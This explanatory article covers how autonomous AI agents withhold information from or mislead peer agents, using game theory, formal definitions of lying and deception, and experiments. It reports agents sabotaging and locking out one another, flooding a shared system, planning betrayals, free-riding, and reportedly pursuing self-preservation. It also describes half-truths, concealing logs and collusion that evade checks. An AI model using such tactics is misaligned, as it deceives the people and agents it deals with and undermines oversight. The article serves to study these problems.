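# Opportunistic Withholding and Misleading Among Autonomous AI Agents

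## Agents with their own goals in an open network

An autonomous AI agent is a program that chooses actions towards a goal without step-by-step human direction. It might buy computing time, repair a company's code or negotiate the price of a used bicycle. Most newer agents are language-model agents, in which a large language model makes the decisions and writes the messages. Agents increasingly encounter peers in their work, meaning other agents in the same system that neither command nor obey them. Peers can help one another, but an agent can sometimes do better for itself by withholding something a peer needs or by getting the peer to believe something false. This is called opportunism when the agent intentionally exploits knowledge that the peer lacks.

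Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, describe such an agent as having a language model, a harness (the software, such as Claude Code or Codex, that lets the model run commands and open files), and its own documents, tools, login credentials and network connections. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Hammond, Chan and colleagues acknowledge in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that the exact boundary between ordinary AI systems and agents is unclear, and they reserve the term "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems.

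Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare. Since then, agents have begun to negotiate with other people's agents over real goods. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 of its employees an agent each and let the agents trade the employees' belongings for a week, an experiment described in *Project Deal* (2026). The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without going back to their owners for approval, and the owners then met and handed over the goods. The market was friendly, since the participants were volunteers from one office with little reason to cheat a colleague, and every agent was one of Anthropic's Claude models. Even so, when Anthropic compared the real market with three simulated runs, a stronger model selling the same item got $2.68 more on average than a weaker one, and the people with weaker agents did not notice they were doing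 worse.

Agents belonging to strangers can now also meet in more open settings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studies ERC-8004, a protocol on public blockchains with registries where agents from different organisations can find one another and deal without any earlier relationship. In June 2026 Mastercard launched a service that lets agents complete transactions with one another, as PYMNTS reported in *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026).

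Exchange between agents still appears limited. OpenAI's personal assistants, called Dots, cannot yet talk to each other, and a member of the team told reporters on 1 December that the company was not actively working on it, according to Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026). Putting many agents in one place does not guarantee much exchange either. In *Interaction Theater*, Shekkizhar and Earle (2026) examined Moltbook, an agent-only social platform with 78,000 profiles, and found that 65% of comments shared no distinctive vocabulary with the post above them.

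### How goals come to differ

The simplest reason agents' goals conflict is that they have different owners. A buyer's agent tries to get a low price and a seller's agent a high one, and both may be serving their owners faithfully. Shekkizhar and colleagues built 488 test scenarios that range from shared goals, such as legal specialists assembling a document they all want finished, to competing ones, such as two companies' agents negotiating a contract. Much AI safety research concerns alignment, which means getting a system to do what its user or developer intends. Hammond and colleagues point out that even if every agent were aligned, conflict would remain wherever users' interests diverge.

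One owner can also create rivals by accident. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite one shared piece of server software, each in a different programming language. At the start, no copy knew that the others existed. The agents quickly took each other's work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. Since they were identical apart from the target language, the instructions alone set them against each other. Across 120 runs per model, the outcome depended heavily on which model was used. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. More capable models were not simply more peaceful, since some of the Mythos runs reached a truce only after one agent had locked the others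 out.

That difference between models also suggests that training leaves dispositions that shape how an agent pursues whatever goal it gets. In a 2024 experiment cited by Hammond and colleagues, Vallinder and Hughes had populations of agents play a repeated game where cooperation helps everyone but requires the cooperator to give something up. Later generations inherited the strategies that had done well. Agents running on Claude cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. GPT-4 agents started near 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often fell below 60%. Those models are long out of date, so the ranking shouldn't be applied to current ones.

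Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that language-model agents can acquire goals that nobody assigned, such as self-preservation. Their evidence comes largely from simulations, including some in which the model was threatened with replacement. Agents can be opportunistic without such goals, because an agent that only wants a good deal for its owner already has a reason to withhold some information.

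### One designer or many

In the early 1990s, researchers in distributed AI drew a distinction that is still useful for classifying these cases. One category is distributed problem solving, in which one designer builds all the agents to serve one overall goal. If the designer finds that a behaviour helps the whole system, such as passing on every useful result, the designer can simply program each agent to do it.

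In one usage, the term "multi-agent system" applies only to programs that come from separate designers, each with its own owner's idea of a good outcome. No one controls all the programs, so no one can make them all generous. A power company's agent will lend electricity to a neighbouring grid, and a telephone operator's agent will carry a rival's traffic, only when doing so serves the company that runs it.

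The designers can still agree on rules for the encounter. Some rules make honesty an agent's best strategy, as second-price bidding does by setting the winner's price at the second-highest bid. Others let agents gain by lying. A rule may bring quick agreements that are far from the best available, or produce the highest total benefit while giving each agent something to gain by breaking it, so the designers have to decide which fault to accept.

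Meta and the AI company Sierra are drafting a common protocol for agents with partners including Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, according to Qazinform's *Meta joins efforts to set new standard for AI agents*. Consumers would decide what their personal agent may access, and companies would limit what it can do on their side. These rules cover permissions, but an agent that stays within its permissions can still mislead the agent it is dealing with.

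A system does not belong in the first category just because its agents have the same owner. Anthropic's three copies ran on one company's machines, but they had contradictory orders and no shared plan, and they behaved like the products of three rival firms.

### What agents hold, and who comes and goes

Peers depend on each other for ordinary resources that can run out, such as computing power and bandwidth. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with automatic requests, 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. An agent's effort is also limited, since an hour spent checking a peer's work leaves an hour less for its own.

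Information is different because an agent can copy a document to a peer and still have it, though it may lose the advantage of being the only one to know what it contains. Access is different again. In some of the scenarios that Shekkizhar and colleagues built, only one agent could browse the web, so the others had to ask it for news.

A dynamic network is a system whose members join, leave and change partners over time. A public marketplace is dynamic in this sense, unlike a fixed team inside one company. Turnover weakens the ordinary reasons for behaving well. An agent that takes a peer's data and gives nothing back may leave before the peer finds out, and a newcomer has no record to check. In Anthropic's words, agents "enter the market with no reputation to lose". But the freedom to change partners also lets a peer drop an agent that treats it badly.

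Agents also reshape the network when they choose partners. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI systems may come to deal more with each other than with humans, for reasons such as speed, cost or compatibility, and could then take on a more central role than anyone intended. An agent at the centre of a network can control more of what the others need. Small changes in who deals with whom can also add up and suddenly change how the whole network behaves.

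Agents can also fail to help without choosing to. When Shekkizhar and colleagues added specialists to a team of agents with a shared goal, requests that had previously reached the right agent often stopped reaching it.

### Share or withhold

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can describe this temptation precisely. In a simple example, two agents, A and B, have different owners, and each has a data set that the other could use. Payoff measures how well an outcome serves an agent's goal, whatever that goal is. Sending the data lowers the sender's payoff by 2, because it uses bandwidth and processing, and raises the receiver's payoff by 5. A strategy is a complete plan for what to do in any situation the agent may face. Here A and B each move once, without seeing the other's move, so each has only two strategies, share or withhold. A's payoff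 comes first in each cell.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **A withholds** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B shares, A gets 3 by sharing (5 received, 2 spent) and 5 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets −2 by sharing and 0 by withholding. Withholding leaves A better off by 2 in both cases, so it is A's dominant strategy, meaning the one that does best whatever the other agent does. The same is true for B, so both withhold and get 0, although each would have gotten 3 if both had shared.

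That outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual sharing is not an equilibrium, because either agent could go from 3 to 5 by not sharing. This pattern is called the prisoner's dilemma, and it can also arise in larger groups of agents that draw on a common pool.

An equilibrium can exist even when no agent has a dominant strategy. Suppose instead that each agent gets its 5 only if both share, perhaps because neither data set is useful without the other. An agent that shares alone now loses 2, and its peer gets 0. A does best to share if B shares (3 against 0) and to withhold if B withholds (0 against −2). There are now two equilibria, one where both share and a worse one where both withhold. A believable promise to share would be enough to reach the better one. In the original table, a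 promise achieves nothing, because an agent gains by withholding even if it is certain its peer will share.

A designer who owned both agents would add the two payoffs in each cell of the original table (totals of 6, 3, 3 and 0), see that mutual sharing gives the highest total, and program both agents to share. If the agents have different owners, someone has to change the payoffs so that sharing is each agent's best choice. Any penalty above 2 for withholding would achieve this. With a penalty of 3, withholding yields 2 against a peer that shares and −3 against one that withholds, while sharing still yields 3 and −2, so sharing becomes dominant. The penalty could be a fine or later loss of business, as long as the agent can be sure of incurring it.

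All this assumes that both agents know the table. Often one of them has private information, meaning facts relevant to a joint decision that the other does not know. Hammond and colleagues explain the harm this causes with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used car. The seller knows the car's condition, but the buyer does not and cannot rely on the seller's description, so the buyer may turn down a good car.

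The same thing can happen when B sells A a data set that A must pay for before testing. Fresh data are worth 5 to A, stale data are worth nothing, and sending either costs B 2. If A thinks the data are fresh with probability *x*, it will pay at most 5*x*. B will not accept less than 2, so a sale requires *x* to be at least 0.4. If *x* is 0.3, there is no sale, even when the data are fresh and a sale would give the two agents a combined gain of 3. B would tell A that the data are fresh, but an agent with stale data would send the same message.

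Bargaining can break down for a similar reason. Suppose A knows that the data are fresh but doesn't know whether sending them costs B 1 or 4, which are equally likely. An offer of 4 always succeeds and leaves A with 1. An offer of 1 succeeds half the time and leaves A with 4 when it does, for an average of 2. So A offers 1, and half the time loses a trade that could have benefited both. Hammond and colleagues argue that general progress in AI may not fix such failures, because they come from incentives rather than a lack of ability. The example supports this, since the low offer is A's best choice and a more capable A would make it too. A way to check the facts would help, but checking also costs something.

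Language-model agents have private information because of how they work. Rauba and colleagues point to the context window, the limited stretch of text a model can take in at once, where each agent has read things that others have not. A model's reasoning is also hard to work out from its internal numbers, and an agent may show its written reasoning selectively or not at all. Rauba and colleagues were considering a supervisor agent and the agents under it, where the supervisor can at least demand to see the work. Peers with different owners have no such authority over each other, and sometimes disclosure would be wrong. For example, Shekkizhar and colleagues describe a law firm's agent that cannot give its client's privileged documents to another firm. An outside observer may therefore be unable to tell whether a silent peer is meeting an obligation or seeking an advantage.

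## What counts as opportunistic withholding or misleading

The economist Oliver Williamson introduced the concept of opportunism in 1975 and described it as "self-interest seeking with guile". A seller who asks a high price for a good cup is only self-interested, but one who hides a crack in the cup is also using guile. According to Luo (2018) in *A Formal Account of Opportunism in Multi-agent Systems*, scholars commonly take guile to include deceit, betrayal, and deliberately withholding or distorting business information, so silence can count as guile as well as lies.

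Economists still don't agree on a definition of opportunism. Luo says this is because they sometimes judge it against a norm of proper dealing, then disagree about what the norm should be. Critics objected that Williamson assumed far too readily that everyone in an economy is opportunistic. One remedy from Williamson's branch of economics is to bring both parties into a single firm, so that they share an interest in the outcome. That isn't possible for agents whose owners intend to stay separate, so the designer of an open network needs some way to tell which dealings encourage guile.

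### The seller and the broken cup

*Reasoning about Opportunistic Propensity in Multi-agent Systems*, by Luo, Meyer and Knobbout, gives a definition of opportunism in formal logic that combines knowledge asymmetry, value opposition and intention. In its example, a seller knows that a cup is broken and sells it to a buyer who doesn't know.

Knowledge asymmetry means that the seller knows a relevant fact, the buyer does not, and the seller knows that the buyer does not. If K_s stands for "the seller knows" and K_b for "the buyer knows", the condition for a fact φ is:

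K_s φ ∧ ¬K_b φ ∧ K_s ¬K_b φ

Here φ is the fact that the sale will leave the seller better off and the buyer worse off, not just the fact that there is a crack.

Value opposition makes "better off" and "worse off" precise. A value is a property that an agent wants the world to have, and each agent ranks its values from least to most important. An action *a* promotes a value *v* if *v* is false before the action and true after it, and demotes *v* in the opposite case:

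promoted(*v*, *a*) = ¬*v* ∧ ⟨*a*⟩*v*

demoted(*v*, *a*) = *v* ∧ ⟨*a*⟩¬*v*

The expression ⟨*a*⟩*v* means that doing *a* leads to a state where *v* holds. One action may change several values, and the agent judges the result by the most important value that changed. The sale promotes that value for the seller, which is having the money, and demotes it for the buyer, which is not owning a broken cup. If the buyer wanted an ornament and cared only about the cup's looks, the same sale would not be opportunism, even if the seller kept the same secret.

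Ranking values this way rules out compromise, so a seller who puts money above fairness will accept any amount of unfairness for any gain. Luo and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they think opportunistic agents ignore other agents' interests rather than giving them less weight. Numerical payoffs are a more flexible way to show the same thing. Suppose B sells A data that B knows is stale. A thinks the data is probably fresh and pays 3. Sending it costs B 2, so B gains 1, while A loses 3 because the data is worth nothing.

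Definitions of opportunism treat intention differently. Luo and Meyer's *A formal account of opportunism based on the situation calculus* (2017) explicitly includes intention in its definition. In the propensity framework, intention follows from rationality, on the assumption that an agent that promotes its own values does so on purpose. In a thesis chapter on monitoring, Luo removes both knowledge and intention from the definition, because a monitor cannot detect an agent's mental states.

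The definition also leaves out withholding that isn't accompanied by another action. Agents in this model can always do nothing, and doing nothing leaves the world as it was, so it can't promote or demote any value. If A never sends B data that B needs, B is no worse off than before, and A's conduct doesn't count as opportunistic. The seller's silence about the crack counts only because the seller also makes a sale. To cover withholding by itself, the definition would have to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had helped. By that comparison, withholding in the data-sharing game above saves A 2 and leaves B worse off by 5.

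Even on that comparison, withholding in the data-sharing game would be selfish but not opportunistic, because both agents know the payoffs and neither exploits the other's ignorance. It would become opportunistic if A pretended to have no data.

### Ability and desire

Many agents that could cheat have no reason to. Luo and colleagues use the term "opportunistic propensity" for an agent's potential to behave opportunistically, which requires both the ability and the desire.

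The ability requires the agent to know something its peer does not, to have an action available that exploits this, and to know that the action is available. Someone with a phone can't call a person whose number they don't know. The desire depends on how the agent compares its actions. One action dominates another if every result the agent thinks the first might have is better than every result it thinks the second might have. The agent discards the dominated actions and chooses among the rest, which Luo and colleagues call its rational alternatives. If selling the broken cup is among them, Luo and colleagues count opportunism as likely, though the seller might still choose something else.

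The framework also identifies situations where opportunism cannot occur, which designers therefore don't need to monitor. It cannot occur if the two agents know the same things, so telling the buyer about the crack would prevent it. It also cannot occur if the agents have identical values, or if their values differ but do not conflict over the action in question. However, agents running identical software can still have different values, as when Anthropic's three copies of one model came into conflict.

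A program can check a whole system for possible opportunism by going through every transition between states. The time this takes is proportional to *nmk*², where *n* is the number of transitions, *m* is the largest number of actions available in any state, and *k* is the largest number of states that an agent cannot tell apart. That is manageable for a small marketplace with a fixed list of moves, but *n* would be enormous for language-model agents, which can send any message they can write. The check also requires information about what each agent values. A designer who doesn't have it must test the value systems the agents might have and assume the worst.

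The framework covers one decision at a time and leaves out reputation, so it may predict cheating where an agent would refrain to protect its future business.

### Lies, half-truths and silence

An opportunistic agent can withhold information from a peer or mislead it in several ways. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) distinguishes four of them by what the agent communicates, what it believes and what it wants the other agent to believe. The table applies these definitions to B, who is selling A a stale data set.

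| Act | What B communicates | What B believes | What B intends | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | A statement | The statement is false | A believes the statement | "The data are fresh." |
| Bullshit | A statement | Neither that it is true nor that it is false | Possibly nothing about A's belief in it | B calls the data fresh without checking |
| Withholding information | Nothing on the point | The unspoken fact is true | A does not come to believe the fact | B never mentions the data's age |
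| Half-truth | A true statement | The statement is true, but A will draw a false conclusion from it | A draws the false conclusion | "My source updates every hour," said of a copy made last year |

Sakama and colleagues use "bullshit" as a technical term, taken from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for indifference to whether a statement is true. An example is a consultant paid by the hour who recommends buying shares with no idea whether that is wise.

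These categories depend on what the speaker believes, so a lie can turn out to be true. If B thinks the data are stale and calls them fresh, B has lied even if the data are in fact fresh. A lie also doesn't have to succeed, and Sakama and colleagues reserve "deception" for cases where the other party ends up with the false belief. The categories overlap, because anyone who lies about a fact or hides it behind a half-truth is also withholding it.

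Some lies aim only to mislead a peer about what the liar believes. In an example from Sakama and colleagues, a crime boss discovers that one of his men is an FBI agent and tells him there are no informants in the organisation. The boss cannot expect the man to believe this, but he can hope the man will think the boss believes it. An AI agent that has caught a peer cheating could use the same trick to hide what it knows.

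According to Viebahn, in *What does it take to tell a lie?*, philosophers widely accept that lying requires asserting something one believes to be false, but they still debate whether the statement must actually be false and whether the speaker must intend to deceive.

Withholding information differs from concealing it. An agent withholds its activity log if it does not volunteer it, and conceals the log if it deletes it before a peer can read it. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* also discusses undermining people's trust in reliable sources. An agent could do this by discrediting a third party that would have told a buyer the truth.

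Sakama and colleagues' definition is about communication, so it does not cover an agent that withholds bandwidth or effort without affecting what its peer believes.

They also rank lying as the worst of the four acts, followed by bullshit, withholding, and then half-truths. They consider half-truths the mildest because the speaker at least says something true, and suggest that an agent caught telling one can perhaps still be trusted not to lie.

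In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are more worried about true statements that mislead, because these pass a simple fact-check. They surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception by language models. All 50 test whether models make things up, but only nine test omission and three touch on misleading with the truth.

Sakama and colleagues mostly rank acts by how blameworthy they are, and Shi and colleagues mostly by how hard they are to catch. A buyer that has lost 3 on stale data has lost the same amount even if every word of the sales pitch was true. An agent penalized only for false statements would also have an incentive to switch to half-truths.

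### Bluffs and promises

An agent can also mislead without saying anything. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates this with a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It either holds its position or retreats, and an opponent who sees this decides whether to attack. The opponent gets 1 point for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The defender gets 2 points if it isn't attacked, plus 1 for holding if strong or retreating if weak.

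In one equilibrium, the defender always holds, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak defender gets 2 by holding and would get 1 by retreating, because the opponent would then attack. When every defender holds, the opponent also does best by not attacking, since it averages 0.9 by leaving them alone and 0.1 by attacking. The weak defender is bluffing, and the bluff works because most defenders are strong.

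Ward and colleagues define deception in terms of behaviour, which avoids having to look inside the agents. An agent believes something if it acts as though it knew it to be true and would have acted differently had it known it to be false. It intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for acting, so that it would have acted differently had the effect already been in place. One agent then deceives another about a claim if three conditions hold:

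1. The first agent intends to bring about the second agent's decision.
2. The second agent believes the claim, and the claim is false.
3. The first agent does not believe the claim.

The weak defender meets all three conditions. It holds its position to prevent an attack, the opponent wrongly treats it as strong, and the defender is not acting on a belief that it is strong. None of the conditions requires a message, so in principle they apply to silence as well as to bluffs.

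The definition excludes honest accidents. If one submarine sends another the true location of a minefield but noise garbles the signal, the sender misleads its partner unintentionally. A tennis umpire who sincerely makes a wrong call also misleads a player, but the third condition isn't met because the umpire believes the call.

This behavioural notion of belief can give strange results. Because the defender always holds, its behaviour does not depend on its strength, so a strong defender does not count as believing that it is strong. This does not matter in the example, because when the defender is strong, the opponent's belief is true and nobody is deceived. However, Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not always reveal what an agent believes or intends.

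B's intentions can change between making a promise and keeping it. If B promises to send A new data on Monday but doesn't intend to, B misleads A about its plans as soon as it makes the promise. If B intends to keep the promise but drops it on Sunday for a better offer, the promise wasn't misleading, but B's silence after that may be. Shi and colleagues count a promise as deceptive only if the model does not intend to honour it. Their example is CICERO, an AI system that planned betrayals in advance while playing Diplomacy, a board game of alliances. If A is still waiting for the data on Tuesday, it can't tell which of the two cases occurred. A language-model agent may also break a promise without any sign in its written reasoning that it has noticed.

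### Hard cases

An agent that keeps its owner's secret is not being opportunistic in itself. Sakama and colleagues note that a householder who refuses to tell a robber where the valuables are does nothing wrong. Following the philosopher Thomas Carson, they treat withholding as wrong when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional duty to provide the information. A law firm's agent has a duty to keep its client's documents confidential.

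But secrecy does not excuse everything an agent does while keeping the secret. Suppose a shop's agent knows that the shop is nearly bankrupt and has been told not to reveal this. It can decline to discuss the shop's finances with a supplier. If it then orders goods on credit, knowing that the supplier assumes the shop can pay, it is using the secret to take the supplier's goods, even though it could have kept the secret without placing the order.

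A reserve price, the lowest price a seller would accept, is harder to classify. Suppose a seller's agent would take 40, a buyer's agent would pay 60, and they settle on 55. The seller has profited from its private information. Whether the buyer has lost depends on what the sale is compared with. The buyer is 5 better off than with no deal, so the sale may not harm it on the test of value promotion and demotion. But it is 15 worse off than it could have been if the seller had revealed its limit.

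Silent withholding, discussed earlier, counts as opportunism only under the second comparison, but that comparison would also make ordinary bargaining opportunistic. Which comparison is right depends on what a peer is entitled to expect, and economists have not agreed on a definition of opportunism because they disagree about such norms. In most negotiations each side knows that the other has a limit and is hiding it, so silence about the limit creates no false belief. An agent that says it cannot go below 55 when it would take 40 is lying, although some human negotiators would consider even that an acceptable part of bargaining. It would help if the owners of agents settled such questions before the bargaining starts.

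Some agents withhold information even when they gain nothing by it. In one experiment, language-model agents failed to pass on information although they had nothing to lose by sharing it. Such withholding can harm a peer as much as opportunistic withholding would, but it is not opportunistic. Raising the reward for sharing may do little to change it if the agent was not responding to rewards.

An agent that causes harm through incompetence does not meet the knowledge condition. For example, an agent that sends stale data because it misread the date does not know that it is harming the buyer. This condition leaves a loophole for an agent that suspects its data are stale and avoids checking, because it never acquires the knowledge that the formal definition requires. If it then calls the data fresh, its statement fits Sakama and colleagues' definition of bullshit, which may be the best reason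 to keep that category in rules for agents.

Luo and colleagues' definition also has no natural place for collusion, because they model one agent acting at a time, with no joint actions. Suppose two sellers' agents secretly agree to charge a buyer 55 when each would have accepted 40. They are honest with each other, so checking their private messages for lies would find none. Neither harms the buyer by acting alone, because if only one raised its price, the buyer could go to the other. Treating the two sellers as a single agent solves the problem, but someone has to discover the agreement first.

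### Whether a language model can intend to deceive

Definitions that require intention are hard to apply to language models, because it is unclear whether a model intends anything. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan warns against describing AI systems with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends", and Pacchiardi and colleagues left intention out of their definition of lying because they think intention has no clear definition for language models.

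Ward and colleagues try to define intention in a way that researchers can test through behaviour. Under their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent, were that action guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage standing if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

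The same test shows that opportunism does not require a wish to harm anyone. The seller of the broken cup intends to get the money and, if the sale depends on it, to keep the buyer thinking the cup is sound. The buyer's loss is unintended, as in the example of Alice's car, because the seller would still sell this cup if the buyer were guaranteed to end up with a broken one anyway. An agent is opportunistic if it acts for its own gain and knows that a peer will bear the loss.

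A researcher could apply the test to B by comparing two runs. In one, a buyer asks whether the data are fresh before deciding whether to pay. In the other, the buyer asks after paying, and B knows that the answer cannot affect the sale. If B calls the data fresh in the first run but stale in the second, that is good evidence that it lied to get the sale. If it calls them fresh both times, it may have had another reason or made a mistake.

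Such evidence has limits. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioural definition matches the one based on an agent's beliefs and goals only if the agent reliably finds the best action when circumstances change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Language models often don't meet these conditions, since a change of wording alone can alter their answers. The researcher would therefore need to run the test many times with different wordings, and B would have to believe what it was told about the payment.

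Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by defining deception as producing outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs. An observer can apply this definition without knowing what goes on inside the model. It also covers accidental misleading, which harms a peer as much as deliberate misleading does. Luo had a similar practical reason for dropping mental states from the definition used for monitoring.

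However, the definition also covers much that is not opportunism. It includes hallucination, where a model states invented facts because its training rewarded fluent answers, and sycophancy, where it agrees with a user because its training rewarded agreement. An agent that invents a source may gain nothing by it and may embarrass its owner. A fine could persuade the owner to switch to a more accurate model, but there was no temptation for it to remove. The word "systematically" may also exclude too much, since read literally it could leave out an agent that is honest in a hundred small deals and lies once in a large one.

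Shi and colleagues take motive into account by placing misleading outputs on a spectrum from side effects of training to strategic deception. To call deception strategic, they want evidence that the system has an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and chose its output for that reason. They recommend addressing the side effects with better training signals and strategic deception with limits on a system's objectives.

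"Withholding" and "misleading" can describe what an agent did and how it affected a peer, which an observer can often establish. Calling the act "opportunism" also makes a claim about why the agent did it, so it needs further evidence, such as conduct that changes when the payoffs change.

Sometimes the evidence of intent is in the agent's instructions. An owner who tells an agent to hide a crack from a buyer intends to fool the buyer, whether or not the model can intend anything. Intent is harder to attribute when the owner asked only for the best possible price and the agent hid the crack without being told to.

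## Withholding shared resources and effort

An agent can withhold without misleading anyone by keeping its share of something the whole group needs. Free-riding means taking the benefit of others' contributions while contributing little or nothing. Free-riding can benefit an agent even when every agent knows exactly what the others stand to gain and lose.

### Four agents and a common pool

Suppose four agents with different owners each have 10 hours of computing time. Each decides, without seeing the others' choices, whether to put its hours into a common pool. Pooled hours are worth twice as much as separate ones, perhaps because they allow a job too large for any one agent. The four agents then split the proceeds equally, regardless of who contributed.

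If all four agents contribute, the pool of 40 doubles to 80 and each ends with 20. If none contribute, each keeps its 10. If one withholds, the other three put in 30, which doubles to 60 and gives each of the four agents 15. The withholder also keeps its own 10, so it ends with 25 and the others with 15.

| Other agents that contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from withholding |
|---|---|---|
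| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 |

In every row, an agent ends up with 5 more units if it withholds. The 10 units it could contribute would become 20 in the pool, but it would get back only a quarter of that, or 5. This holds whatever the others do, so withholding is the dominant strategy, as it was in the two-agent data game. The other 15 units would have gone to the three peers, so each of them loses 5 when the agent withholds.

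Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, give the general formula for an agent's payoff:

payoff = (*e* − *c*) + *αC*/*N*

Here *e* is what the agent starts with, *c* is what it contributes, *C* is the total that all the agents contribute, *α* is the multiplier and *N* is the number of agents. An agent gets back *α*/*N* for each unit it contributes, so it does better by withholding whenever *α* is less than *N*. Withholding *c* units gains it *c*(1 − *α*/*N*), which is 10 × (1 − 2/4) = 5 in the example. The group as a whole gets back *α* for each unit contributed, so it gains from contributions whenever *α* is greater than 1. The agent's interest therefore conflicts with the group's when *α* is between 1 and *N*.

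With a multiplier of 5, each unit would return 1.25 to its contributor, so even a selfish agent would contribute. Adding agents increases the gain from withholding. If 64 agents share a pool that still doubles, a contributor gets back 1/32 of each unit, so an agent gains almost 9.7 units by withholding 10.

As in the data game, withholding here is selfish, but it is opportunistic only if an agent exploits private information, such as the size of its own holdings. Suppose one of the four agents says it has only 4 units, contributes those and secretly keeps 6 more. If the others contribute everything, it ends with 23 units and they end with 17 each. It gains 3 units by lying, and it looks to its peers like a poor agent that gave all it had.

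The example also covers a single round with no consequences. If the four agents expect to meet again, the prospect of losing later contributions may outweigh the 5 gained by withholding. A sufficiently reliable penalty would also outweigh that gain.

### Drawing down a shared stock

Agents can also take too much of a resource they already share. GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether language-model agents can avoid this. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules of the fishing version, in which a lake holds up to 100 units of fish. Each round, every agent chooses how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100. The stock collapses if it falls below 5. A game lasts at most 12 rounds.

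The lake can replace a catch of up to 50 per round. If four agents take 10 each, it refills every time, and each agent ends the game with 120. If one agent takes 25 while the other three still take 10, the total catch of 55 leaves 45, which doubles to 90. The next catch leaves 35, which becomes 70, and the one after that leaves 15, which becomes 30. In the fourth round the agents try to take 55, but only 30 remain. The greedy agent has caught 75 and can get at most 25 more, so it ends with no more than 100, less than the 120 it would have caught by taking 10 each round.

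A more careful selfish agent would take 20. That brings the total catch to exactly 50, so the lake's fish stock never shrinks, and the agent gets twice as much as each of its peers for as long as they tolerate it.

In the four-agent pool, withholding gains an agent 5 whatever the others do. With a shared stock, an agent's best catch depends on the others' catches and on how much time is left. A fish left in the lake can become two by the next round, but the agent that left it may catch neither. Leaving fish gains an agent nothing if the others are about to empty the lake, and a selfish agent has no reason to leave any in the last round.

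Overharvesting can also destroy a shared stock for good, whereas four agents that all withhold from the pool today can start again tomorrow with a fresh 10 units each. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which one round of intensive harvesting by everyone permanently destroys a full stock.

### Free-riding on a real network

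Free-riding was a problem on computer networks long before language-model agents. *Free riding on Gnutella* (Adar and Huberman, 2000) sampled 24 hours of messages on Gnutella, a network where people exchanged files directly between their computers, without a central server. Almost 70% of users shared no files, and the top 1% of sharing computers returned nearly half of all search responses. Free-riding was about equally common across internet domains, so no single group of users was responsible.

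Adar and Huberman could not trace who downloaded what, so some of the users who shared nothing may also have taken little. The users decided whether to share, and their software carried out that choice. The study shows that a large open network can run for a while on the contributions of a few generous members, partly because copying a file doesn't use it up, as running a task uses up computing time.

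### Which language models free-ride

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether language models would free-ride without being told to. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a game like the four-agent example, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. Each round, every agent chose one of two groups, then decided how much to contribute to that group's pool. In one group, members could also pay a token to reward another member with 1 token or fine it 3. If everyone contributed everything, each agent would end the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

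The prompts explained the rules but set no goal. The agents could not send messages, and the experimenters reshuffled their labels every round, so no agent could build a reputation for generosity. An agent counted as free-riding if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free-riding | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
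| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, and in this experiment that often led them to the dominant strategy, which was to contribute nothing. One o1-mini agent noted that the others had been giving about 10 tokens and concluded that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". But when every agent in a group reasons this way, they all end up worse off. The o1-mini agents earned slightly less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or fined anyone. The high-effort o3-mini agents contributed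 more than the o1-mini agents but earned even less. Only fines could have pushed the average below 40.

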